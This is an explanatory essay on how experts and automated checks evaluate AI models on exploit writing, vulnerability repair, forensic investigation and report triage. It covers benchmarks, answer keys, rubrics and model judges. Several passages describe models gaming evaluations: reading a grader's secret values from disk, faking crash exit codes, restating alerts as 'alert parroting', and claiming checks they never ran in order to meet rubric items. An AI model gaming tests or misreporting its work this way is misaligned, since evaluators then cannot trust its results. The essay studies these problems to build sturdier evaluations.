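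In a large experiment, a program can save experts considerable time. Lee and Brumley planned 2,337 runs, each with up to 300 rounds of work by the model. At 45 minutes a run, a single judge would have needed about 1,750 hours.

The remaining hours require more skill than ordinary marking. Lee and Brumley had to modify the V8 JavaScript engine itself and show that a model couldn't fake any of the steps. In early prototypes, a submission could read the marker's secret numbers from the disk, or imitate a crash by exiting with the code that a crash produces, and they closed both loopholes. Their reasoning applies only to V8, so building the same checks for another JavaScript engine would mean working out much of it again.

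Stricter marking can also reject real exploits. To prove that it has taken control, a model in ExploitBench must make the engine's main thread perform a particular action, whereas ExploitGym accepts any route to the flag. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that ExploitBench's check rejects some exploits that ExploitGym would pass, but they prefer it because it is closer to what an attacker would have to do to a real browser. Only someone who knows browser security well can judge whether that realism justifies rejecting those exploits.

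After the runs, people still have to read the suspicious passes. In ExploitBench, a program searches the transcripts for eleven kinds of problem, such as attempts to touch protected files, and flags those runs for the researchers. The researchers also read some transcripts at random and, like METR with its cheating runs, have to decide what counts.

Teams that test whole attacks do even more work at the start. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes how scenario writers divide each scenario into steps and rate how difficult each step would be for a person, using written scales for 21 skills. A colleague reviews the ratings before the company uses the scenario. The writers do this once per scenario, however many models they test.

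How much these methods save therefore depends on how long a benchmark stays useful. Yan reports a best CyberGym score of 22.0% from the original experiments, and GLM-5.3 reached 85.3% about a year and a half later. The tests used different software around the models, but the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement. Irregular also sees benchmarks for individual security tasks starting to become too easy. Experts then have to create harder tasks, which presumably take longer to build.

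One response is to automate the construction of the tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks that cover finding, demonstrating and repairing flaws, and its designers automated as much of the construction as they could. This saves work at the start, but some of that work may still have to be done later. CyberGym's makers also relied on automation, using a model to rewrite developers' notes into task descriptions. They reported only 18 incomplete patches, but Ding and Wu later flagged 217 tasks whose repaired version still contained some or all of the original flaw.

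Execution checks probably reduce total expert hours when many models attempt the same tasks. They save much less time on a new patch or vulnerability report, which experts review only once.

### Proofs in place of tests

An execution check can confirm that a flaw exists but can't rule one out. In one part of the AI Cyber Challenge, teams received 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false, and had to say which were real. Three teams endorsed a report mainly when they had an input that triggered the flaw, so they had no way to reject the false ones. Two other teams relied on a language model's assessment instead and judged 10 and 9 of the 13 reports correctly.

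Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small checking program verifies every step. The checker rejects an invalid step whether a person or a model wrote it, so models could write very long proofs that no expert ever reads.

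Attempting a proof could have exposed a faulty repair in HTSlib, a library for genetic data. One of its functions read memory before the start of a list when it received a negative position. The developers added a check that rejects positions below zero, but the code subtracts one before it uses the position, so the function still reads outside the list when the position is zero. Anyone trying to prove that it never does so would have failed at that case. GLM-5.3's input crashed only the old version, so the repair looked sound. Ding and Wu then constructed an input that crashed the new version as well.

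The same kind of proof would not have helped with libavif, because a patch can keep every memory access legal and still get the colours wrong. Rejecting such a patch would require a specification that defines the correct colour of every pixel. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* defines an effective patch as one that fixes the flaw, introduces no new ones and preserves the program's intended behaviour. The last condition is the hardest to specify, because few programs have a complete written account of what they should do.

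An expert therefore still has to judge the specification. This should take less time than reading the code, because a rule such as "never read outside the list" is short and applies to thousands of functions. Rules about who may see which records are longer and depend on the organisation.

A specification can also be wrong in a way that is easy to overlook. If it assumes that every image file is well formed, a program with a flawless proof may still crash on the first malformed file an attacker sends. To catch this, the expert has to notice a case that the specification leaves out, which is as hard as noticing the administrator account missing from an incident report.

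## Can forensic work be marked against a known answer?

A program can test an exploit by running it, but it can't run an incident report, so marking a report automatically requires a known answer. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) write in *SIR-Bench* that "real investigations have no flags", meaning no planted answers to check against. The investigators' final report may be the best account available, but it is still an expert opinion and can't include what they missed or what the intruder erased.

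Evaluators can get a known answer by staging the incident. In such a constructed case, somebody carries out the events on a test machine, records each step, and gives the model only the disk or the logs. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline* (Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon, 2025) describes a simple example. A user on a Windows 11 machine downloaded Firefox, searched for SQL injection (a way of attacking databases), opened a tutorial on it and shut the machine down. The researchers filmed the screen and took notes, then found the traces of these actions in a timeline that a forensic tool had built from the disk.

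### Turning 129 incidents into 794 cases

Begimher and colleagues, who work for Amazon's cloud-computing business, staged attacks on a much larger scale. They began with the company's incident-response records, removed anything that identified a customer, and extracted 129 attack patterns. Each pattern describes the attacker's steps, the systems involved and the kinds of records the attack left.

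Software then builds a cloud environment like the original, with servers, storage and user accounts, and attacks it from a separate account. In one scenario, the attacker logs in with a leaked access key, takes on the permissions of another account, lists the stored files and copies them out. The steps follow the same order as in the original incident but run faster. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records the activity as it would for a customer.

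A language model wrote variations on 129 patterns by changing names, regions and times, and sometimes by swapping one attack technique for another with a similar purpose. Security engineers reviewed every variation and rejected about 15% because the sequence was unrealistic or left too little evidence. The final set of 794 cases has 475 attacks and 319 false alarms, in which something innocent looks suspicious, such as a storage folder that its owner has deliberately made public.

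The software produces a first answer key by matching each attack step to the log entries it caused. Engineers then add conclusions that require inference, such as that an attacker who creates a user and then an access key is preparing a way back in. They also delete findings that nobody could reasonably get from the logs. Five engineers with three to eight years' experience did this work, with one labelling each case and another reviewing it.

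The answer key marks some findings as novel, which means the agent (a model that can use tools) can discover them only by investigating. If the alert reports that somebody used stolen credentials, an agent can restate this in more detail and appear to have investigated, which Begimher and colleagues call "alert parroting". A novel finding must be absent from the alert, provide independent evidence, and require searching the logs or using another tool. For example, the agent could name the storage folder that the thief opened. Without this distinction, an agent could score well by learning that alerts about stolen credentials are usually real.

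The engineers agreed on whether a case was an attack or a false alarm 94.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. Any disagreement is slightly odd, since the software had either carried out an attack or not. The paper gives the same two figures for a separate exercise, in which analysts decided whether an agent's findings matched the answer key, so one pair may be a mistake.

The engineers agreed less on which novel findings belonged in the key. Their lists overlapped by 81.3% on average, measured as the number of findings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two engineers who each list ten findings, with nine in common, would score 9/11, or 82%. If the second engineer could see the first one's labels, as reviewers usually can, the overlap would probably have been lower had they worked independently.

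### How Amazon's agent scored

The researchers tested one agent, which Amazon had built, and averaged its results over ten runs.

| Type of incident | Cases | Attacks detected | False alarms rejected | Novel findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 298 | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Brute force (guessing passwords) | 194 | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Misconfiguration | 175 | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
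| Malicious file execution | 127 | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |
| Overall, as reported | 794 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% |
| Overall, recalculated from the four types | 794 | 97.1% | 68.6% | 33.9% |

The agent missed only 14 of the 475 attacks, but it usually found less than half of what the engineers expected from a thorough investigation. The reported average coverage of 41.9% is probably too high, because it equals the highest of the four figures it averages, which is impossible when the figures differ. An average of about a third fits those four figures better. The paper also reports that more cases had at least five novel findings than had at least three, which is impossible too.

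The recalculated rate for rejecting false alarms matters because Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with human analysts, who they say reject 70–80% of false alarms and detect 85–90% of attacks. Their total puts the agent within the human range for false alarms, but the breakdown puts it just below. The human figures are not a baseline for the benchmark, because they come from operational records and nobody gave analysts these 794 cases.

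Such an agent's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmark, 60% of cases are attacks, and at the reported rates about 84% of the agent's warnings are correct. If only 50 of every 1,000 alerts were attacks, the same agent would flag about 49 attacks and 253 innocent events, so only one warning in six would be correct. Amazon considers the benchmark's mix close to what its responders see, but another company's mix may be very different.

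Amazon supplied the incidents, wrote the answer key and built the agent, so the agent's developers and the engineers may share assumptions about what a good investigation includes. The researchers did not test a competing agent, and as of April they had not released the cases. Reporting the weak coverage does count in their favour, since a company that only wanted to advertise its product would be unlikely to draw attention to it.

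The paper attributes the 18.0% for malicious files to CloudTrail, which records requests to the cloud account but not the programs that run on a server. However, the engineers should already have deleted findings that CloudTrail couldn't support from the answer key. Either some of those findings stayed in the key, or the agent missed evidence that was available.

Despite these problems, an answer key saves a great deal of marking. Ten runs of 794 cases produce 7,940 reports. At 45 minutes per report, one expert would need 5,955 hours to mark them, or almost three years of full-time work.

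### Matching a report to the key

Even with a key, grading requires deciding whether a sentence in the agent's report means the same as a sentence in the key. Begimher and colleagues first used a language model for this, but human annotators frequently disagreed with its results. The researchers then switched to ROUGE-L, a text-overlap score based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It is fast, needs little compute, and always gives the same result for the same texts.

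A score above 0.42 counted as a match, because this threshold agreed best with human decisions (91.3% of the time). The threshold was chosen to fit those decisions, so agreement on new reports could be lower.

One version of ROUGE-L divides the number of shared words by the length of the sentence in the key. Suppose the key contains the ten-word finding "the attacker copied the customer file using the backup account":

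| What the model writes | Shared words, in order | Score | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker never copied the customer file using the backup account | 10 | 1.0 | No |
| The attacker copied the customer file using the admin account | 9 | 0.9 | No |
| An intruder stole client records through svc-bkp | 0 | 0.0 | Yes, if svc-bkp is the backup account |

Such extreme cases were presumably rare in Amazon's sample, because otherwise the agreement with human annotators would have been much lower. But an agent with a different writing style could lose marks for its wording alone, so using the score to compare agents from different companies is risky.

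Studiawan and colleagues also used text overlap, and they warn that "He is 25" and "He was born in 2000" would score badly against each other, though they can mean the same thing. They gave ChatGPT-4o about 2,000 lines of their Windows timeline and marked its output with ROUGE and a similar score called BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. When they asked for suspicious events without further help, its answer scored 0.147 on BLEU. It had searched for words such as "delete", "wipe" and "malware", a sensible start, but the answer key listed other events.

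When given the list of keywords used to make the answer key, ChatGPT scored 0.945. Most of the remaining errors were in details, such as writing four backslashes where the key had two. In another task, it had to combine low-level entries into meaningful events, such as a web search. It scored 0.077 alone and 0.999 when the researchers gave it the program that had produced the key. With the program, ChatGPT was running code, and the researchers say it wasn't interpreting the events independently.

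### Questions with exact answers

Evaluators can avoid the wording problem by asking questions with only one correct answer. *DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) combines 700 multiple-choice questions based on professional exams and official documents, 150 short exercises with a hidden flag, and 500 cases from NIST's programme for testing forensic tools. In the NIST cases, the model has to write a program that finds particular text on a disk image, including in deleted files.

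The best models answered about 93% of the exam questions correctly. The exercises come in sets of three versions of the same task, and GPT-4.1 solved all three versions only 28% of the time. The best result on the NIST cases was five solved out of 500. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and none are reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The gap is still a good reason not to infer practical skill from exam results.

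Marking against exact answers failed some models that found the right answer but returned it in the wrong format. A misplaced bracket could invalidate a correct list of files. To distinguish between models that solved almost nothing, Cherif and colleagues gave partial credit on the NIST cases for four steps, such as choosing the right search term. GPT-4.1 scored 38.5% with partial credit, although it fully solved only one case.

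Other forensic benchmarks could copy the way these exercises are scored. A correct answer earns one point, a skipped question earns none and a wrong answer loses two. GPT-4o solved 46 exercises and GPT-4.1 solved 47, but GPT-4o scored higher because it skipped 18 questions while GPT-4.1 attempted everything. An investigator who admits not knowing does less damage than one who accuses the wrong person, but most scoring systems give a skipped question and a wrong answer the same score.

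*AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) extends the use of NIST's material to five mechanical tasks: searching for text, recovering deleted files, rebuilding files from fragments, reading the Windows registry (a database of settings), and recovering data from SQLite, a common database format. The framework uses 10,968 test scenarios and can mark the output of ordinary forensic tools or of code written by a model.

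The paper tests the marking software rather than any AI model. For most of the jobs, the researchers submitted NIST's answers or data extracted from its files, and received perfect scores. This shows that the software accepts correct answers, but not that it rejects every bad one. A rebuilt image, for example, counts as correct if it opens and at least 20% of its bytes match the original. Wickramasekara and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't judge the meaning or context of a result. It can check whether a model's code recovered a deleted message, but somebody else has to decide whether the message matters to the case.

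### Finding an attack in the logs

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that is closer to an investigator's job but still has short answers. It has 51 scenarios and four tasks: deciding whether an alert is real, and finding how an intruder kept access to a machine, moved to another machine or stole data. A program marks the answers by comparing details, such as the time of the theft and the name of the stolen file, with the answer key.

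The researchers staged 25 of the scenarios and took the other 26 from a large exercise by DARPA, the agency behind the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA had published a written record of the attacks, but its times often differed by seconds from those in the logs, so three researchers used file names, process numbers and other details to find the right entries. If they had relied on the written times, a model that read the logs correctly could have failed.

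The tests covered five models from 2025. On the DARPA data, every model recognised all five attacks in the alert task, but they also flagged between 8% and 80% of the harmless stretches of log as malicious. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini found both data thefts with no false reports, though two thefts are too few to show much.

The models did worst at finding movement between machines. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7 of 19 instances and reported 30 that weren't in the answer key. Anand and colleagues give its false-positive rate as 0.05% because they divide those 30 by all 61,121 log lines. An analyst checking the model's 37 reports would find 81% of them wrong.

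Scores also depended heavily on the instructions. After seeing the models' mistakes on some of the staged scenarios, the researchers rewrote the prompts. For data theft, they added examples of what attackers do and an instruction to ignore temporary files. GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of reports that are correct, rose from 0.12 to 0.62. Some of this improvement probably came from telling the model what counted as theft in the answer key.

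### What an answer key can get wrong

An answer key can omit true findings. Suppose an incident has 12 real findings and the engineers listed 10. One agent reports those 10, and a better one reports all 12. Both score 100% on Amazon's measure of coverage, while Anand and colleagues' method counts the better agent's two extra findings as false positives. Amazon's measure also doesn't penalize false findings, so listing more findings can raise an agent's score but never lower it.

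Staged cases sometimes contain findings that the answer key doesn't list. For example, a test server connected to the internet may attract a real attacker during the exercise. In the DARPA data, at least four of the five models made the same 19 false reports. In 18 of these, the models relied heavily on suspicious names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs", and were probably wrong. But four of the 19 involved activity that was hard to label without knowing more about the organisation, such as someone disabling a system's integrity checks. Anand and colleagues kept DARPA's verdict that all of it was innocent.

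Evaluators can also assume that nothing is missing. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) had GPT-4 extract evidence from 2,000 rows of data from a phone. It returned 42 items, 40 of them correct. They report that it found 100% of the relevant evidence, "assuming no relevant evidence was missed". To measure omissions, they would have needed a complete list of the relevant evidence in those rows.

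**Staged evidence is usually cleaner than real evidence.** In Anand and colleagues' own scenarios, nobody else was using the machines during an attack. Most of their DARPA attack scenarios cover only about 20 seconds around the attack, so somebody had already found the right moment. A real timeline can contain millions of lines, but ChatGPT received 2,000. Amazon's cases include more background activity, but the engineers discarded variations with too little evidence, and every false alarm has a clear innocent explanation.

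As a result, these benchmarks rarely test whether a model can recognise that the evidence is inconclusive. Amazon's answer key allows only "attack" or "false alarm". Even the exercises that reward skipping a question have solutions. Anyone who constructs a case could test this with little extra work by deleting the decisive log before giving the model the evidence, and accepting only "cannot tell" as correct.

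**Published answers can end up in training data.** Khatiwala and colleagues tested GPT-4 using a phone image from contests that the forensics company Cellebrite ran in 2021 and 2022, and checked the results against Cellebrite's solutions. They didn't test whether GPT-4 had seen those solutions in training, so any effect on the results is unknown.

Cherif and colleagues change the log lines, keys and attacker's actions each time they generate an exercise, so a memorised answer fails, though a memorised method may still work. Amazon's variations could help in the same way, but its 794 cases come from 129 patterns, about six per pattern. An agent that misunderstands one pattern may fail every variation of it, so the results are less certain than if the cases were independent. Keeping cases secret protects better against memorisation, but then outsiders can't find mistakes in the answer key.

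An answer key may be less accurate than the model it is used to mark, as the registry tests in AutoDFBench show. NIST provides the registry files but no list of their contents, so Wickramasekara and colleagues used a program called regipy to make the key. Regipy therefore scored 1.0 on every test it could complete. A second program scored about 0.95 on most tests, but 0.25 on one and 0.0036 on another. It may have failed, formatted the same data differently, or correctly read something that regipy got wrong. The score doesn't show which, and a model that wrote a better registry reader than regipy would lose marks for it.

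A record of staged actions is less vulnerable to this problem. If the software copied a file at 02:14, that remains true however capable the model is. The answer key is weaker where it relies on engineers' judgement about which inferences count and which findings are unreasonable to expect. A model that can extract more from the logs than engineers with eight years' experience may report the findings they deleted from the key.

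Amazon's agent, with coverage of about a third, is still far from this limit. For a stronger agent, an expert could check the findings that don't match the key and add the true ones to it. The engineers who wrote the key would have missed those findings or thought them impossible, so checking them would probably take someone more experienced.

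## Can experts write the marking scheme and leave the marking to a model?

An expert who marks 50 answers to the same forensic task makes many of the same checks 50 times. The expert can instead write those checks down once as a rubric, a marking scheme that splits a good answer into separate criteria. A language model, the model judge, then checks whether each answer meets each criterion, and the expert rechecks a sample of its decisions. Amazon's researchers replaced a model judge with text matching because people often disagreed with its decisions, but model judges have done better in some other fields.

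### How a rubric works

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected what they believe is the largest public set of rubrics for law and finance. They had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. Each criterion has a weight, such as 8 to 10 points for something essential or 1 to 3 for a useful extra. The weight is negative for things that make an answer worse, such as discussing a tax rule that doesn't apply. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the sum of the positive weights.

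A criterion has to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information needed to mark it. The last rule matters most when the judge is not an expert. For example, a judge needs legal knowledge to mark "gives the correct deadline for appeal", but can mark "says that the deadline for appeal is 30 days" just by reading the answer.

A second expert reviewed and edited each task. An independent expert later checked the finished rubrics and accepted 93.9% of the criteria, which leaves about one disputed criterion per task. This kind of review can catch a wrong criterion, but a reviewer may not notice what is missing from a sensible list.

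### A rubric for the 02:14 claim

In the earlier example, a model examined a company's logs and reported that "the attacker copied the customer file at 02:14 using the backup account". A short rubric for reports on that incident might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | What marking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| States the time zone of the copying | +4 | Reading the report |
| Names the log that the time came from | +4 | Reading the report |
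| The log has an entry for the backup account reading the customer file at the stated time | +10 | Looking up one entry |
| Compares the copying with the account's usual backup schedule | +7 | Reading the report |
| Says whether the intruder could have changed the log | +5 | Reading the report |
| Includes everything else the intruder did on the server | +10 | A fresh investigation |
| Blames a named person without evidence of who was using the account | −8 | Reading the report |

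The positive weights add up to 40. The one-sentence answer earns only the 10 points for the log entry, so it scores 25%. A longer report that misses only the intruder's other actions scores 75%, even if it leaves out the administrator account created at 02:31, which still gives the intruder access. To catch such omissions, an evaluator can fail any report that misses an essential criterion, whatever its total.

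Nobody can mark a report against the criterion about the intruder's other actions without knowing what those actions were. Whoever staged an incident already knows and can write "reports the administrator account created at 02:31", which a model can mark by reading the report. In a real case, an expert has to investigate before writing such a criterion. The rubric then saves time only if there are many reports on the same incident to mark, as when an evaluator tests several models on it.

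The criteria that a judge can check just by reading the report are also the easiest for a model to meet without doing the work. The model can write that it compared the copying with the backup schedule when it never opened the schedule, and the judge would need the transcript to find out. It can also get the five points for log tampering by writing that the intruder couldn't have changed the log, even if that is false.

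### Model judges compared with experts

Akyürek and colleagues tested their method on 101 tasks. Two experts and several models read answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers report Cohen's kappa and macro F1. Macro F1 averages a judge's performance on the criteria that were met and those that weren't, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common mark.

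| Judge | Kappa with the experts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. A kappa of 0.589 is modest for criteria that were meant to be objective, and both experts could be wrong on some of them. Because the experts and the models used the same rubric, the test shows that the models could apply it, but not that the total score matches what an expert would think of the whole answer.

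How experts design the criteria makes a large difference to how closely a model's marks match human marks. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions and used them to mark long reports by AI systems that search the web. The model judges' agreement with human marks (macro F1) was 0.72 to 0.76 when they could mark a criterion only as met or not met, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also choose "partially satisfied".

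Some of this gap comes from how macro F1 is calculated. If the marks are evenly divided, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three, so the judges beat guessing by roughly 0.2 in both cases. Yes-or-no criteria are still a sensible choice, because the three AI systems ranked in the same order under both methods and partial marks gave people and models another way to disagree.

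Adding short examples to a criterion raised agreement by one to three points. Having a model rewrite and expand the experts' criteria did much more harm, reducing macro F1 to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the longer wording changed what the criteria meant. An evaluator therefore shouldn't take a specialist's brief notes and have a model turn them into a rubric unless the specialist checks the result. (The "experts" in this study had strong backgrounds in science or engineering, but weren't specialists in each topic.)

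*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite order. A model drafts each rubric from an expert's reference answer, and experts then revise it. For each task, experts also mark one answer by GPT-5 and explain every mark, and senior experts check their work. The judge model reads this marked answer as an example before it marks other answers.

*Xpertbench* reports a score of 52.0% for this method, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge and the experts agreed minus the share in which they disagreed. If there were no ties, they agreed 76% of the time and disagreed 24%; any ties would lower both figures. Guessing would score zero, so the judge clearly learned something about the experts' preferences. Because expert marking is expensive, the researchers used the method on only 245 of their 1,346 tasks.

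Writing rubrics also takes a lot of time. Sharma and colleagues put more than 2,800 hours of human work into their 101 questions, or about 28 hours each. In the hypothetical study described earlier, marking every answer by hand took 22.5 hours per task. On those figures, an evaluator who tests three models once would save no time by writing rubrics, and would start to save time only by reusing them in a second study.

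### Small judges and the official answer

The judge may not need to be a strong model if it has a good rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two inexpensive models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then marked all the answers three times.

The answer being marked explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. Making a judge reason harder changed the average mark it gave by less than 1% of full marks. Six judges based on more powerful models gave nearly the same scores. Lin tested only fairly capable judges, so the result doesn't show how small a judge can be.

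Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers and not from the judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when Lin deleted the criteria but kept the exam board's official answer, where there was one. When Lin removed both, it fell to 0.628 and the judges gave higher marks.

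The judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, probably because they could work out the answers themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the gap between good and bad answers shrank by about two thirds. As Lin notes, a judge without the official answer has to answer the question in order to grade it.

That is a problem for security work, because nobody has an official answer to a new vulnerability or a real break-in. A model judge can check whether a report explains its reasoning, but it has to do much of the task itself to check whether the reasoning is right. If the judge is no better at the task than the model it is marking, it may miss the same things.

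The study also had no human marker. Lin tested the judges on an empty answer sheet, which they gave zero every time, and on the official answers, which they gave 99% of full marks on average. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a teacher would have agreed with the marks in between.

### Good rankings from unreliable marks

A model can judge reliably enough to compare other models and still be unreliable on a single answer. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three leading models scored 32 other models on 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On individual answers, the intraclass correlation was only 0.67, so about a third of the variation in scores came from the judges.

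Both can be true because random errors tend to cancel out in an average. If a judge's scores on a ten-point scale are typically off by two points in a random direction, the average of 100 scores will typically be off by only 0.2 points. The best and worst models in this study averaged 7.8 and 1.2, so errors of that size would hardly change the ranking. An evaluator can therefore use such a judge to compare the average scores of very different models, but a maintainer can't rely on it to decide whether one particular report is real, because a single score keeps its full error.

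The judges also agreed least about the best models' answers. Song and colleagues think this is because judges reward polish, which separates good writing from bad but not from excellent. A simpler explanation may be that good answers differ less from one another, which can lower a correlation even if the judges disagree no more than before. Lin saw this on exam questions without published criteria, where reliability was only 0.466 although the judges' scores were no further apart than usual.

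One of the writing tasks, a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China, gives better evidence that judges reward polish. Two judges gave it 9.9 and 9.3 out of ten and praised its confident revenue forecasts, even though China had banned that kind of business in 2021. When the researchers made the judges write down relevant background knowledge before scoring, the 9.3 fell to 6.5, but the 9.9 didn't change. A judge could similarly praise a well-organised incident report that relies on the wrong log.

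Across all the tasks in that experiment, writing down background knowledge made the judges agree less. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement was partly an illusion. But each judge also wrote its own rubric, and judges with separate rubrics barely agree. Giving them the same headings restored 62% of the agreement. Some of the drop must therefore come from the different rubrics, which is a good reason to give every judge the same one.

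### Judges that make the same mistakes

An evaluator might add a second judge of a different kind to catch the first one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two classifiers, Jev and Decider, which return a probability for each permitted mark and no explanation. It compared each classifier with three language models on 5,003 existing human marks for essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and similar texts, none of them about security.

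The classifiers often did about as well as the language models at a small fraction of the cost. But when Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong mark 96.0% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. For Decider the figure was 86.5%. More expensive language models repeated the errors too. Using a classifier first and sending its uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the best possible cut-off.

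Some of these errors may be disagreements about the marking rules. The human mark was often an average rounded to the nearest level, and on most of the graded material the model judges read a different version of the instructions than the human markers did. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't treat two agreeing models as two independent opinions. Suppose each of two judges wrongly passes 100 of 1,000 bad reports. If their errors are independent, they will both pass about 10 of the same reports. If the second judge repeats 90% of the first one's errors, they will both pass 90.

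Experts who recheck only the answers on which the judges disagree will miss most of the errors the judges share, so their sample should also include some answers on which the judges agree.

### What analysts want from a report

The studies so far concern law, school exams, web research and general writing. In the closest study for security, *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) cover reports from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems and investigate alerts. Most of the organisations the researchers contacted had no written standard for a good report, although their experienced staff tended to look for the same things.

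The researchers, who work for Panasonic, took the required contents of a report from 13 public guidelines. They then interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a report good or bad, and drew 11 criteria from their comments. Several concern the reader's next decision, such as whether the report reaches a clear conclusion, ranks its recommendations by priority and explains the effect on the business. Others concern the analysis, including whether the report links its evidence to its conclusion, compares the event with past activity and explains what the affected machine is for. One practitioner complained that reports often just list the addresses that communicated, leaving the reader to find out which systems they belong to.

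Okada and colleagues turned the criteria into a checklist of questions, such as whether the report gives the source of its evidence. They kept the questions general so that the checklist would suit many organisations. The drawback is that, although a model can easily check whether a report gives a source, it can't check from the report whether that source supports the conclusion.

To test the checklist, a practitioner and one of the researchers independently applied it to ten real reports. They agreed on whether a report satisfied an item just over 60% of the time. If each had said yes half the time, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.2. The two raters then discussed their largest disagreements and revised the wording, which may have improved agreement. But if experienced people don't agree on the marks for these items, nobody can show that a model marks them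 accurately.

The researchers then built MESSALA, a system in which a model rates reports using the checklist. They report that its ratings matched experienced practitioners' views better than two general-purpose methods did. This suggests that the checklist gives a model useful information about security reports. Outperforming those methods is a lower standard than the one in *PRBench*, where the best model judges matched a second expert.

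### Elastic's triage agent

Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, uses a model to judge vulnerability reports from outside researchers. All the figures here are the company's own. In *Agents vs. agents*, Elastic says it received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer usually needs 30 to 60 minutes for each report, and most don't describe a vulnerability that Elastic needs to fix.

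The reports come through HackerOne, which filters them with its own AI first. Elastic's agent, which uses Claude, then works through eight stages:

1. Summarise what the report claims.
2. Decide whether it describes a security problem or normal behaviour.
3. Work out what a realistic attacker would gain.
4. Check that the product and version are still supported.
5. Rate the severity.
6. Decide whether a machine could reproduce the problem.
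7. Recommend what to do.
8. Look for bias in the analysis, such as accepting the reporter's own severity rating.

A separate review then challenges the conclusions. If the report seems worth reproducing, another temporary machine runs the reporter's steps on a test copy of the software. The agent rejects about 70% of reports before the reproduction step. A person makes the final decision on every report.

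The stages resemble a rubric, and experts wrote much of what goes into them. For example, some Elastic features are supposed to fetch data from other servers, and a general-purpose model could easily mistake this for a flaw. Crashing the software with one crafted request counts as a bug, but flooding it with thousands of requests does not. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe flooding.

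The company says that the agent agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports, at a cost of about $2 per report. That percentage says little about the agent's usefulness without the number of valid reports among the 764 and the kinds of errors it made. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 reports are valid. Three very different systems could all agree with the human decisions on 85% of them:

| System | Valid reports rejected | Invalid reports accepted | Cost of the errors |
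|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 150 | 0 | $3,000,000 |
| Makes both kinds of error | 30 | 120 | $613,500 |
| Never rejects a valid report | 0 | 150 | $16,875 |

The costs are based on the assumptions that missing a real flaw costs $20,000 on average and that accepting an invalid report wastes 45 minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. The two systems have identical agreement rates, but a company would be foolish to use the one that rejects everything and might be delighted with the one that never rejects a valid report.

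The 85% may also overstate how well the agent would do on new reports. Elastic repeatedly adjusted its rules using its full collection of more than 3,300 reports, which probably includes the 764. A fairer test would use reports that arrived after the rules were fixed. But the past decisions could themselves be wrong, so the agent may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with them.

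Having a person make the final decision helps only if that person looks carefully at the rejected reports. If they spend 45 minutes on each, the agent saves no time. If they glance at the agent's summary and approve it, they will miss many of the valid reports that it wrongly rejected. The expert time saved therefore depends on how quickly a person can check a rejection.

### Answers that the authors didn't expect

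The most serious objection to rubrics is that experts can only write criteria for what they foresee. A rubric is therefore most likely to be wrong about novel work, which is also where an evaluator most needs an expert.

The rubric for the 02:14 claim shows how this could happen. Suppose the intruder copied the customer file at 23:40, deleted that log entry and forged the one at 02:14. One model accepts the forged entry and wrongly says nobody could have changed the log, but gets everything else right. It scores 100%. A better model finds traces of the earlier copying in the disk's file records and reports the forgery. It loses ten points because the log has no entry for 23:40, and scores 75%, so a model judge that follows the rubric correctly will prefer the wrong answer.

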